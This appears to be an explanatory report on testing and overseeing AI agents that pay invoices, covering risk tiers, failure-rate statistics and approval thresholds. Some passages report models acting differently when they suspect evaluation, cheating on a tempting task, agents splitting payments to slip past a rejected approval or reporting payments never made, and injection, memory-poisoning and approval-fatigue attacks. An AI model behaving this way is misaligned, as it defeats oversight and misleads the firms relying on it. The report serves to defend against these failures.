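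The formula also lowers scores sharply for human oversight. With an autonomy score of 3, even an agent with the maximum impact and tool scores reaches only 26, so a trading agent can never enter Tier 1 as long as somebody reads its logs each day. But reading the logs in the evening doesn't stop the morning's trades, and in the invoice firm's case, a day's delay could cost €210,000. If a person approved every payment, the invoice agent would score 9.2, the same as the read-only document indexer in Narayanan and Nagaraj's example. It would then receive the lightest tests, and the firm would rely on the approver to notice bad payments.

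Counting oversight when rating an agent is somewhat circular, since the tier is supposed to determine how much oversight the agent needs. A firm could avoid this by first rating the agent without oversight, using that tier to choose the oversight and tests, and separately recording the lower score that counts oversight. It could also set a minimum tier, so that any agent with a tool for making irreversible payments starts in Tier 2 or above.

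Counting tools can also misstate an agent's risk. The indexer has 60 read-only tools, and a formula that added them up would rank it near the top. The cap at 20 prevents this. The number of tools alone can still raise an agent's tier unless its other ratings are low, although Narayanan and Nagaraj say it never can. An agent with an impact of 5 and an autonomy of 4 scores 12 without tools and 16 with 20 tools that read internal data, which moves it from Tier 3 to Tier 2. Underrating an agent is more dangerous than overrating it. A firm could list a computer-use agent's browser as one tool, which would add at most 2 points to the score. Counting the systems an agent can reach would be safer than counting its tools.

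#### Splitting one agent into several

Suppose the firm replaces the invoice agent with three smaller ones. The first reads invoices, the second matches them to orders and the third pays. All three have an autonomy rating of 4. With impact ratings of 4, 5 and 9, they score 9.8, 13.6 and 23.6. The paying agent stays in Tier 2, but the other two fall into Tier 3. The agent that reads the invoices now gets the lightest tests, even though any amount it misreads goes straight through to the payment.

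IMDA advises against a single "all-powerful" agent, and splitting an agent into several allows each to have narrower permissions. But IMDA also warns that interacting agents can behave in ways that nobody could predict by testing each one alone. This problem shows up when a chain of agents makes wrong payments even though every agent in it has passed its own tests.

As a remedy, Narayanan and Nagaraj propose mapping which agents use one another's output. When an agent fails a test, the software blocks every agent that depends on it, directly or indirectly. In their simulation of 17 agents, a failure in the trade-execution agent blocked six others and left the remaining ten running. This contains a failure once a test has found it, but it doesn't change the tiers, so the invoice reader would still get only the light tests. To fix that, the firm has to classify the three agents as one workflow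 and test each to the standard required for the most dangerous.

#### Owners who rate their own agents

A manager who wants to deploy an agent soon has a reason to give it a low risk rating. If the invoice agent ran with full autonomy, an impact rating of 9 would give it a score of 30.8 and put it in Tier 1, while a rating of 8 would give it 27.8 and leave it in Tier 2. Few people could say with confidence which rating is right. Across a whole firm, this bias would produce a cluster of scores just below the cut-offs.

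Narayanan and Nagaraj have the business owner set the impact rating and the chief risk officer or a delegate countersign it. The autonomy rating needs the same scrutiny, since one point of autonomy can matter more than one point of impact. According to IMDA, PwC Singapore divides the work similarly for an agent that drafts reports. The owner of the use case confirms that it serves a legitimate business need, and a separate technology-risk team supports the risk assessment and advises on controls. A second signature helps only if the signer can refuse and has looked at the agent's actual permissions, which may not happen when a risk officer receives 200 forms in a week.

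#### Tiers that are too broad or out of date

Tiers can also go wrong when a category is too broad. Hsu's example is the AAA credit rating, which before the 2008 crisis covered both ordinary corporate debt and complicated bundles of mortgage securities. In Narayanan and Nagaraj's inventory, Tier 2 includes an agent that puts market data into a standard format, and the invoice agent would also fall in that tier. If both agents received identical controls, those controls would be wrong for one of them.

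Hsu's example of an outdated category comes from Silicon Valley Bank, which collapsed in 2023. Banks and supervisors had sorted deposits by type, such as retail or wholesale, but in the run on the bank, whether a deposit was insured mattered most. Hsu advises banks and regulators to revisit their AI frameworks frequently until best practices emerge.

An agent's tier can become outdated within hours. If a developer gives the drafting agent a payment tool, its tool score rises from 3.5 to 8.5, but its risk score rises only from 6.2 to 8.2, so it stays in Tier 3 even though it can now send money. Narayanan and Nagaraj propose that software rescan an agent's configuration after every recorded change and on a regular schedule, which would catch the new tool. But recalculating the score would not change the agent's tier, because a person sets the impact rating. The score reaches 25, and the agent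 moves to Tier 2, only when someone raises that rating from 2 to 9. The rescan therefore needs to suspend the new permission until the owner and the risk officer have rated the agent again.

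## Measuring how often an agent fails

A risk tier can require an agent to pass certain tests, but the firm still has to decide how many failures it will accept. A release criterion usually depends on the failure rate, the share of tasks that the agent gets wrong. So does a stop trigger, because ten failed payments in an hour are alarming only if the firm normally sees one. The failure rate also helps a firm choose the amount above which a person must approve a payment. Some thresholds don't depend on the failure rate. If the invoice agent has no permission to delete supplier records, that limit works equally well however often the agent errs.

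### What counts as a failure

Suppose the firm counts a failure whenever the agent pays the wrong amount or the wrong party. A duplicate payment is a failure, because the supplier was owed nothing the second time. Refusing to pay a genuine invoice doesn't count as a failure, since it wastes a clerk's time but loses the firm no money. The firm should count refusals separately, because otherwise an agent that became more cautious could appear to get worse while it was getting safer.

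*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), a review of the field, describes the severity of agents' failures as heavy-tailed, meaning that most do little harm and a few are catastrophic. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) therefore measures how often agents broke a rule separately from how bad the worst breach was, weighting low, medium and high severity at 0.25, 0.5 and 1. It also leaves safety out of its overall reliability score, because an average would hide the risk from an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a disaster in the other 1%.

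Testers need to look at an agent's steps as well as its result. An agent that never checks for a purchase order will still pay every genuine invoice correctly, so a test set without false invoices would not expose the fault. JPMorganChase's *Response to Consultation*, sent to the FSB in July 2026, recommends checking key intermediate steps and watching for signs such as an agent querying databases it doesn't need. Testers should check the result in the bank statement and the ledger, since an agent can report a payment it never made. Under the strictest measure in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, an agent passes a task only if every repeated run succeeds, leaves the stored data correct and has no side effects.

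### Choosing the test invoices

The simplest representative test uses a random sample of last year's invoices, which clerks have already settled. The sample will contain few unusual invoices, such as credit notes or bills in a foreign currency. The firm can test the agent on extra unusual invoices, but it should report the agent's failure rate on them separately so that they don't distort the overall rate.

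The answer key needs checking too. τ-bench, one of the two benchmarks in Rabanser and colleagues' study, simulates customer service. Earlier researchers had found errors in 24 of its 50 airline tasks, including wrong answers and ambiguous instructions, so Rabanser and colleagues used only the other 26. A firm trying to measure a failure rate near 0.5% can tolerate few such errors. If clerks had settled 1% of last year's invoices wrongly, an agent that paid all 600 test invoices correctly would appear to fail on about six of them. Someone therefore has to examine each apparent failure by hand before counting it as the agent's error.

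Running the same invoice several times is useful because an agent can succeed on one run and fail on the next with identical input. But repeats are a poor substitute for new invoices, because an agent often gets the same result each time. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, runs each task six times. Its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, includes tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours. An agent built on GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of these, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

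If the agent succeeded half the time on the mixed tasks, running 100 such tasks six times each would measure its average success rate about as precisely as running 140 different tasks once, despite taking 600 runs. The invoice firm should therefore test the agent on 600 different invoices, then repeat some of them to see how much its behavior varies.

### How many clean tests are enough

Suppose an agent fails on a share *p* of tasks, and its results on different tasks are independent. The chance that it gets through *n* tests without a failure is:

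(1 − p)ⁿ

Setting this chance to 5% and solving for *p* gives roughly 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If an agent passes 600 tests without a failure, the firm can say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below 0.5%. An agent with a true failure rate of 0.5% would have only a 5% chance of passing all 600 tests. To support a rate below 0.01%, the firm would need 30,000 tests without a failure, which is the number of invoices it handles in 30 working days.

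Any failures in the test raise the number of tests required. The table gives approximate numbers at 95% confidence.

| Failure rate to rule out | Tests needed with no failures | With one failure | With three failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 | 475 | 775 |
| 0.5% | 600 | 950 | 1,550 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 4,750 | 7,750 |
| 0.01% | 30,000 | 47,500 | 77,500 |

The firm has to choose the number of tests and the number of permitted failures before testing starts. If it kept testing until it saw 600 clean results in a row, even a poor agent would eventually pass. If developers fix a fault the test exposed, the retest needs new invoices, because the fix may work only on the old ones.

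Permitting no failures also often rejects good agents. An agent with a true failure rate of 0.1%, a fifth of the 0.5% the firm wants, would pass all 600 tests only 55% of the time. A firm that can run more tests should use a larger sample and permit a few failures.

Long tasks are harder to complete reliably because every step is another chance to fail. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete 20 steps without an error about 82% of the time, since 0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82. To get 99.5% of 20-step tasks right, it could make only about one error in 4,000 steps. This calculation assumes that the steps are independent and every error is fatal. In practice, an agent may notice an early mistake and correct it, or one misread figure may make all the later steps wrong. The firm should therefore test the whole job from invoice to payment and use per-step rates mainly to find the weak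 steps.

### The invoice agent's test result

Suppose the firm tests its agent on 600 past invoices and finds three wrong payments. The estimated failure rate is 0.5%, with a 95% range of roughly 0.1% to 1.5%. At 1,000 invoices a day, the best guess is five wrong payments a day, but the true average could be as low as one or as high as 15.

The agent passes if the firm's release criterion was "an estimated failure rate below 1%", but fails if it was "95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%", because with three failures the firm would have needed about 775 tests to reach that confidence. The second criterion is better because under the first, the firm could test 20 invoices, find no failures and release an agent whose true failure rate might be above 10%.

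The three failures also deserve more attention than the percentage. If all three came from one supplier that prints its totals before tax, the firm could send that supplier's invoices to a clerk. Three unrelated mistakes would be more worrying, because the firm couldn't predict which invoice the agent would get wrong next.

### What studies of agent reliability have found

Two agents with the same average success rate can differ greatly in how far a firm can depend on them. Suppose two agents each get 90% of invoices right on every run, but the first always fails on the same tenth while the second fails on a random tenth each time. If both process the same invoices five times, the first gets 90% of them right all five times and the second only 59%. A firm can find the invoices the first agent gets wrong and give them to a person.

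Rabanser and colleagues, at Princeton University, measured this kind of difference in 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. Besides τ-bench, they used GAIA, a benchmark of 165 tasks that involve browsing the web, handling files and reasoning over several steps. They ran every task five times, with randomness set to zero where the model allowed it. In further runs they reworded the instructions, renamed data fields and made tools fail 20% of the time.

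The models had become much more accurate over those two years, but their overall reliability had improved only slightly, with moderate gains on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA. Models that could solve a task often solved it on some runs and failed on others. Smaller models were frequently as consistent as larger ones or more consistent, perhaps because larger models have more ways to approach a task. Most models handled broken tools and renamed fields well, but some did noticeably worse when the same instruction was reworded.

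The study's consistency score may partly explain the slow progress. For a task with success rate *p*, the score is (2*p* − 1)², so an agent that always fails gets a perfect 1. A newer model that solves the same task four times out of five gets 0.36, although a firm would prefer it. For a firm choosing between agents, a better measure is the share of tasks that each gets right on every run.

The study also asked each agent how confident it was after completing a task. An agent is well calibrated if it is right 80% of the time when it reports 80% confidence. Recent models were better calibrated than earlier ones. But a firm that wants to send doubtful invoices to a clerk also needs discrimination, meaning the agent reports lower confidence on the tasks it gets wrong. If an agent reported 99.5% confidence on every invoice and was right on 99.5% of them, it would be perfectly calibrated, but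 its confidence scores would not help the firm choose which invoices to check. Discrimination had generally improved on τ-bench but not noticeably on GAIA, where some of the newest models were worse.

The safety results were better. The newest models broke far fewer rules in the customer-service tasks, and most of their breaches were of low or moderate severity. Wrong charges and refunds were still the most common kind of breach across all the models, which matters for an agent that pays invoices.

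These findings are a reason to test for consistency, but firms could not take a failure rate from them. The study used another language model to judge safety breaches and tried only one software setup per benchmark. Developers have since released stronger models. The samples are also small for this purpose. If a model had never failed on the 26 airline tasks, that would show only that its failure rate on such tasks was probably below 11%.

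### Why a long time horizon doesn't qualify an agent to make payments

METR's time horizon is probably the best-known measure of what agents can do. METR times human experts on a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and has agents attempt the same tasks. It fits a curve relating each agent's success rate to the time the experts took. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts the agent will succeed half the time. Suppose the model behind the invoice agent has a 50% horizon of 27 hours.

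A horizon of 27 hours means that the agent fails half the time on tasks that take an expert that long, but it doesn't establish how rarely the agent fails on much shorter tasks, such as an invoice that takes a clerk three minutes. In a January note on the measure's limits, METR (2026) warned that a horizon does not mean people can delegate all shorter tasks, and that some tasks are worth automating only at a success rate of 98% or more. At 98%, the invoice firm would still make 20 wrong payments a day.

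Extending METR's curve to the 99.5% success rate a payment agent needs doesn't establish whether the agent's time horizon is minutes or hours. METR's 80% horizons have been about a fifth as long as its 50% horizons. On a logistic curve with that slope, a 50% horizon of 27 hours would correspond to a 99.5% horizon of about three and a half minutes, roughly the time an invoice takes. However, METR (2026) found in March that other reasonable curves could cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raise their 80% horizons by up to 100%. If both changes applied in full, a logistic curve through the new points would put the 99.5% horizon at about two and three-quarter hours.

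For similar reasons, METR doesn't report a 99% horizon. It estimates that it would need about 300 highly diverse tasks for each range of task lengths, the same number that the rule of three gives for a 1% failure rate. The share of tasks with errors would also have to be far below 1%. If 2% were broken, no model could score above 98%, and every model's 99% horizon would be measured as zero.

The horizon also varies with the type of work. In a follow-up study, METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks in which the agent operates a computer by looking at the screen. An agent that pays through the bank's website does that kind of work. The time horizon is useful for tracking progress over several years, but a release criterion for payments has to be based on tests of that task.

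### Why a measured rate may not hold in use

#### Different invoices

An agent's measured failure rate depends on the mix of tasks in the test. Suppose the invoice agent fails on 0.2% of invoices in familiar formats and 5% of those in new formats. If new formats make up 6% of the test, the overall rate is about 0.5%. If the firm then takes over a competitor and new formats rise to 20% of its invoices, the rate more than doubles to about 1.2%, although the agent hasn't changed. The earlier test would no longer show whether the agent meets the firm's release criterion.

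The firm can reduce this problem by measuring each type of invoice separately and sending untested types to a clerk. It can also track the share of invoices in new formats, which rises before anyone has counted the extra mistakes.

#### Model updates

An update to the model can change an agent's behavior even if no one at the firm has changed the agent. JPMorganChase lists this among the failures a firm should plan for, along with changes to the tools and data sources an agent relies on. IMDA recommends a formal process for managing changes, because small ones can have large effects in a complex system. A pre-release test result therefore needs an expiry condition, such as "valid until the model, its instructions or its tools change".

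Retesting after each change helps, but a small retest can easily miss a decline. If an update doubled the failure rate from 0.5% to 1%, a new sample of 600 invoices would contain six wrong payments on average instead of three, a difference that chance could easily produce. A firm can test more efficiently by running the old and new versions on the same invoices and having a person examine only those on which they disagree. This requires the supplier to keep the old version available, which the firm could ask for in the contract.

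#### Attackers who adapt

Using an agent's past failure rate to predict future failures assumes that new tasks resemble a random draw from past ones. A fraudster instead looks for inputs that make the agent fail. Suppose one invoice layout in 10,000 makes the agent pay the wrong account. The agent would fail on 0.01% of random invoices, but a fraudster who found that layout could use it on every invoice. Rabanser and colleagues left deliberate attacks out of their study, so their results do not cover this risk.

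For higher-risk agents, JPMorganChase recommends testing whether someone can induce the agent to act outside its purpose or permissions. It also recommends monitoring live work for attacks such as hidden instructions in a document or false data planted in the agent's memory. Before release, a firm can require, for example, that none of 500 test attacks leads to a payment. Passing would show that the agent resisted those attacks, but the rule of three would not apply to new attacks that criminals invent. The firm therefore needs limits that hold even when a new attack fools the agent.

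#### Models that suspect a test

A model may also behave differently because it suspects it is being tested. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests new models before their release. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of runs in one such test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. The model may not have believed that it was, or acted on the possibility, so the figure alone doesn't show how far off the test results were.

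Evidence is mixed on how agents' behavior changes when they suspect they are being tested. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, OpenAI, 2026) compared how agents handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in comparable real work. All six models did worse in the tests, the opposite of what one would expect if models behaved better when they suspected a test. Telling an agent that it was in a test did not significantly change its score, but telling it what the test measured did. Correct and false descriptions moved the score in opposite directions.

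A small experiment on a newer model suggests the opposite. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, took a task designed to tempt models into cheating and added one line saying it was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while its predecessor's fell only from 57% to 53%. peralice tested a single task and calls the result tentative. Anthropic's audit found that awareness of being tested had shaped a choice in 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. But cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that the company barely estimates whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

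This means the measured failure rate used for a release criterion could be too low or too high, and running more tests won't correct it. The rule of three accounts for chance in the sample, but 30,000 tests that the agent recognises as tests would all have the same bias. The problem is probably mild for ordinary invoices, since a copied invoice looks just like a live one. It is more serious for staged frauds, where an implausible supplier or a too-convenient instruction can show the agent that it is being tested.

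Tests built from real work give a model fewer clues that it is being tested. OpenAI tests models on samples of real conversations before release, according to TechNews' *OpenAI「部署模擬」以真實對話模擬實際上線環境，提前找出 AI 風險* (2026). The invoice firm can go further by having the agent prepare payments for each day's actual invoices while clerks still make the real payments. Any difference between the agent's payments and the clerks' means that one of them made an error.

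#### Measuring the rate on live work

Each of these problems can appear after release, so the firm has to keep measuring. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* argues for relying less on tests before release and more on staged deployment, live monitoring and repeated authorisation. A staged rollout limits the damage while the firm gathers evidence. If the agent started with a random tenth of the invoices, it would handle 600 in six working days. Starting with a single supplier would be simpler, but even if the agent handled 600 of that supplier's invoices without error, the firm would learn little about how it will handle the others.

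After the full release, a clerk could check 30 randomly chosen payments a day. Over 20 working days, this would produce a sample of 600 current payments, as many as in the original test. If a fault raised the failure rate to 5%, the clerk would have a 79% chance of finding at least one wrong payment on the first day. JPMorganChase considers periodic spot checks suitable for lower-risk systems and says higher-risk ones may need more continuous oversight.

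The firm shouldn't rely on suppliers' complaints to measure how often the agent fails. A supplier will soon call if it is paid €600 too little but may keep quiet if it is paid too much, so a count of complaints would miss many overpayments.

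## Deciding when an agent must ask a person

The invoice firm's €2,000 approval trigger has so far been arbitrary. Now that the firm has measured how often its agent fails, it can calculate the amount at which a person's review is worth the cost. It first has to decide which actions need such an amount, because the agent should never take some actions and can safely take others on its own.

### Forbidden, with approval, or free

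JPMorganChase recommends in its July letter to the FSB that firms set "escalation boundaries", the points at which an agent should stop, ask for confirmation or leave the decision to a person. The boundaries depend on an action's consequences, reversibility, sensitivity and impact outside the firm. A firm might prohibit some actions, require one or two people to approve others, add further controls where the risk calls for them, and let the agent do the rest freely.

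For the invoice agent, the result might look like this.

| Action | What decides it | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Read an invoice or a purchase order | It changes nothing | Free |
| Draft a ledger entry | A clerk can reverse it | Free |
| Pay a supplier | The loss grows with the amount, and the firm recovers only half | Free up to an amount, then approval |
| Change a supplier's bank details | One error misdirects every later payment | Approval |
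| Send bank details outside the firm | The data is sensitive, and nobody can recall it | Forbidden |
| Delete a supplier record | The action is hard to reverse, and the job doesn't require it | Forbidden |

The order in which software checks these rules matters. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (Huang and Zhou, 2026) describes an "approval gate" that checks the forbidden list first, then the free list, and sends anything on neither list to a person. A careless entry on the free list therefore can't override a prohibition, and an action nobody anticipated, such as asking a supplier for a refund, goes to a clerk for approval. IMDA is stricter about unanticipated actions and advises denying them by default.

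A firm also has to decide how long an approval lasts. An IMDA case study describes CodeBuddy, a coding agent that Tencent's engineers use. CodeBuddy must ask before it edits files, and the approval expires at the end of the session. An approval to run a command can last for the whole project, but CodeBuddy asks again if a later command of the same pattern looks suspicious. In the invoice firm, a clerk's approval of one payment to an unfamiliar account shouldn't cover the next ten.

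### The amount at which review pays

Reviewing a payment saves money only if the agent made a mistake, the reviewer catches it and the firm couldn't have recovered the money anyway. Let *p* be the agent's error rate, *u* the share of a wrong payment that the firm fails to recover, *c* the share of errors the reviewer catches, *A* the amount and *k* the cost of a review. Review pays when:

p × u × c × A > k

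Dividing by the first three terms gives the break-even amount, k / (p × u × c).

The firm measured an error rate of 0.5% in its test, and it recovers half of each wrong payment. Suppose a reviewer catches 80% of errors and spends four minutes on each invoice, which costs €4 at €60 an hour. Since 0.005 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.002, a review saves an average of €2 per €1,000 of the payment, so it covers its €4 cost when the payment is €2,000 or more.

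The test allowed for an error rate anywhere from about 0.1% to 1.5%, and the break-even amount varies just as widely.

| Error rate | Break-even amount |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | €10,000 |
| 0.5% | €2,000 |
| 1.5% | About €700 |

More data would narrow the range. If the firm checked 2,400 payments and found 12 wrong, the estimated error rate would still be 0.5%, but the break-even amount would lie between roughly €1,150 and €3,900. A cautious firm could start near the bottom of the range and raise the trigger as it gathers more evidence.

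The calculation assumes that an error puts the whole payment at risk. That is true when the agent pays the wrong supplier, but if it pays €2,200 on a €2,000 invoice, only €200 is at risk. If most of the agent's errors were like this, the break-even amount would be about ten times higher.

#### Counting the reviewers

With an approval threshold of €2,000, a person must approve 300 invoices a day. At four minutes each, the reviews take 20 hours, which is full-time work for two and a half people, and cost €1,200. On average, 1.5 of the 300 invoices are wrong, and the reviewers catch 1.2 of them. Each error caught therefore costs €1,000 in review time, the same amount the firm saves by stopping a wrong payment of €2,000.

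If the firm assigns only two people, they have 3.2 minutes per invoice. They must either work faster or leave 60 invoices unpaid every evening. Most managers would probably prefer that they work faster, at least until this caused a problem.

The formula can make faster review look better than it is. A one-minute check that costs €1 and catches 20% of errors also breaks even at €2,000, but it prevents only a quarter of the losses that the four-minute check does. A firm that looked only at the break-even amount could cut its review time by three-quarters without noticing that its losses from errors would rise.

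The same formula can set the amount above which dual authorisation is required. JPMorganChase and the FSB's draft both mention dual authorisation but give no figure. The first reviewer misses 20% of errors. If the second reviewer independently catches 80% of those, the second review catches another 16% of all errors and saves more than it costs for amounts above €10,000. If the second reviewer trusts the first and catches only 20% of the missed errors, the threshold rises to €40,000.

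### What the formula leaves out

Some actions, such as deleting a supplier record or disclosing bank details, have no invoice amount. The firm could estimate a cost for each, but whether the agent must ask a person would then depend almost entirely on the estimate. It is simpler to decide these cases by type of action, as in the first table.

The formula also treats one loss of €100,000 as equal to 100 losses of €1,000, although a €100,000 loss reaches the board's limit for a single event. The firm might reasonably require two approvals for any payment large enough to cause such a loss, regardless of the formula's result.

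Errors that occur together are a bigger problem. An error rate of 0.5% could mean five scattered mistakes a day or one day in 200 on which every payment is wrong. The break-even amount is the same in both cases, but only a cap on the total of unapproved payments would limit the loss on the bad day.

A supplier can also stay under the trigger by splitting a €7,800 invoice into four of €1,950. The firm can respond by applying the trigger to the total paid to each supplier and each bank account over, say, a week. This can also catch payments split by the agent itself. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, points out that agents are designed to look for another path after a person denies a request. An agent trying to get a supplier paid might split a payment that a reviewer had just rejected.

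### Amount, type of action or stated confidence

A monetary amount is the easiest trigger to program and audit, but many agents don't handle money. Other triggers use the type of action or the agent's confidence. In *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents*, Cheng, Cheng and Siu (2026) suggest requiring approval when an action is high-risk or the agent's confidence is low. They would use fixed rules for plainly restricted actions and a language model to judge ambiguous ones, but they don't supply tested cut-offs. In *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems*, Goujon (2026), an IBM architect, sketches escalation thresholds by risk level and amount but also supplies no tested cut-offs, leaving calibration to future work.

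Triggers based on the type of action need software that can recognise the type. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, built a classifier that sorts an agent's tools into categories such as spending, sending and deleting. In a simulation that blocked one category at a time, the classifier missed 14% of the tools it should have blocked and wrongly blocked 4% of the rest. Yan concludes that the classifier isn't reliable enough to be a security boundary on its own. Invoice software with five known tools avoids this problem, since someone can classify them by hand.

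People also disagree about which actions are risky. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, had a language model play three reviewers with different temperaments and label 125 actions by a coding agent. The "cautious" reviewer labeled 45 of them safe, and the "pragmatic" one labeled 87 safe. Human reviewers might agree more or less than simulated ones, but a firm should still define "high-risk" in writing before asking several people to apply the definition.

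Low confidence is a good extra reason for an agent to ask a person, but high confidence is a poor reason to skip a review that another rule requires, because agents can be confident when they are wrong. Yan tested a version of a confidence trigger by sending the classifier's low-confidence answers to a person. The share of tools that wrongly got through without review fell only from 14% to 11%, while unnecessary interruptions rose from 4% to 7%. Only 3 of 120 tools fell below the confidence cut-off. The classifier was confident in many of its mistakes, and an agent fooled by a forged invoice may be just as sure.

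The firm can combine these triggers by calculating a separate review threshold for each kind of invoice. In the earlier example, the agent failed on 0.2% of invoices in familiar formats and 5% of those in new ones. With the other figures unchanged, review is worth its cost above €5,000 for a familiar format and above €200 for a new one. Compared with a single threshold of €2,000, these two thresholds shift reviewers' time toward the invoices the agent is more likely to get wrong.

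### Whether people catch the errors

The 80% catch rate is the least certain number in the calculation. Coding agents offer the most evidence because they ask for permission so often. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts, compared with 93% in the company's earlier *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Most commands are harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. Users also reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents, which suggests that they exercise judgment when they have something substantial to judge.

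Anthropic also measured directly how often people catch dangerous commands. It hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

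Anthropic had an interest in the outcome, because it used these results to justify making the automated check its default. The testers also weren't working on their own projects, and a developer protecting a live database would probably do better than 13.6%. The decline over a session is harder to dismiss, because the testers had as little at stake early on as later.

People did much better in Yan's experiment, which simulated a day with a personal assistant. In one group, 34 people without software backgrounds approved or denied each of 18 actions, and they blocked 59.6% of the seven that went beyond what the user had asked for. The descriptions were in plain language, the whole study took about 11 minutes, and more than a third of the actions were suspect, so the task was less monotonous than reviewing invoices when one payment in 200 is wrong. But the figure may understate people's vigilance,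 because one of the seven actions was a call to the airport to confirm a flight, which many users might welcome.

#### Errors that look normal

Reviewers find it hardest to catch errors that produce plausible results. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people programming tasks with an agent that wrote correct code, code that visibly failed, or code with a hidden defect that passed the available checks. Participants readily spotted the visible failures. They often missed the hidden defects while remaining highly confident, because they ran generic checks that couldn't have revealed the problem or misread the evidence when they found it.

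An invoice with two digits changed in the bank account number has a hidden defect of this kind. A reviewer could study it for four minutes and find nothing wrong unless the screen also showed the account the firm used last time.

Approval prompts often lack such information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of file damage by agents and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had set the agent to proceed without asking, some to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files. Because the sample contains only failures, it can't show how often review prevented damage.

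Watching an agent live is also difficult. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), human supervisors helped agents avoid manipulative website designs, mainly by ending the task when the agent did something unexpected. But the agent's written plan and its actions appeared in separate panels, and eight participants said they had to switch back and forth and often missed actions.

#### Deferring to the machine

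Even a careful reviewer may accept a wrong answer because a machine proposed it. This is an example of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on automated output and discount evidence against it. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with AI suggestions, some of them deliberately wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of cases correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Among very experienced readers, the rate fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

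Other medical evidence is milder. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts made an estimate before they saw the AI's advice. Across 560 assessments, they abandoned a correct judgment after wrong advice 38 times, or about 7%, and corrected a wrong one after right advice 29 times. The advice was right in some of the 560, so the 7% isn't comparable with the radiologists' results. But making an estimate first may have made the experts more willing to defend their own judgment.

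Automation bias seems to be stronger when reviewers care less about the task. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found the bias and four that didn't. Many of the nine used online workers with no stake in the decision. When experts did a task from their own job, the evidence for bias was much weaker or absent. This is encouraging for a firm whose reviewers are experienced accounts clerks.

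Whether reviewers correct an agent also depends on how much effort it takes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment with 2,784 people, who were less likely to correct an AI's mistakes when doing so took extra work. If approving an invoice takes one click and rejecting it means filling in a form, the firm is discouraging reviewers from reporting errors. IMDA suggests that, for high-risk actions, reviewers write a justification whether they approve or reject.

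#### What a low catch rate does to the trigger

None of these studies measured how well clerks review invoices, so the firm can't take its catch rate from them. If the true rate is 20%, the break-even amount rises from €2,000 to €8,000 because each review is worth less. If the firm kept the trigger at €2,000, it would still spend €1,200 a day on 300 reviews but catch only about one error every three days.

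Under the formula, the firm reviews fewer payments when its reviews are poor, because the formula compares the price of a review only with what that review saves. A bad review of a €3,000 invoice saves less than the €4 it costs. But payments between €2,000 and €8,000 are no safer than before, so the firm has to improve the reviews or find another control for those payments.

### Fewer and better-placed approvals

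Asking for fewer reviews can improve them. Turan models a reviewer who catches every dangerous action up to a set number of reviews, then becomes 2 percentage points less reliable with each further review, down to a minimum of 20%. When that number was 25, the safest policy sent 64% of a coding agent's actions to the reviewer and let 42% of the dangerous ones through. Sending every action to the reviewer let 57% of the dangerous ones through, because fatigue made the reviewer miss more.

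Under this model, the invoice firm would catch more errors if it split the reviews among more people. If each reviewer can handle 50 invoices before tiring, three people sharing the 300 invoices would catch about 76% of the errors, while one person reviewing all 300 would catch about 39%. Turan assumed how the catch rate falls as workload grows and didn't measure it in people, although the testers in Anthropic's study also got worse as they saw more prompts.

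Attackers can also exploit a reviewer's fatigue. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind anticipates attacks designed to cause approval fatigue. In Turan's simulation, an attacker who hid one malicious action among 50 routine ones succeeded 40% of the time when the system sent most routine actions for review, and never when it sent about a quarter of them. A fraudster could try this on the invoice firm by sending dozens of routine, genuine-looking bills before the false one.

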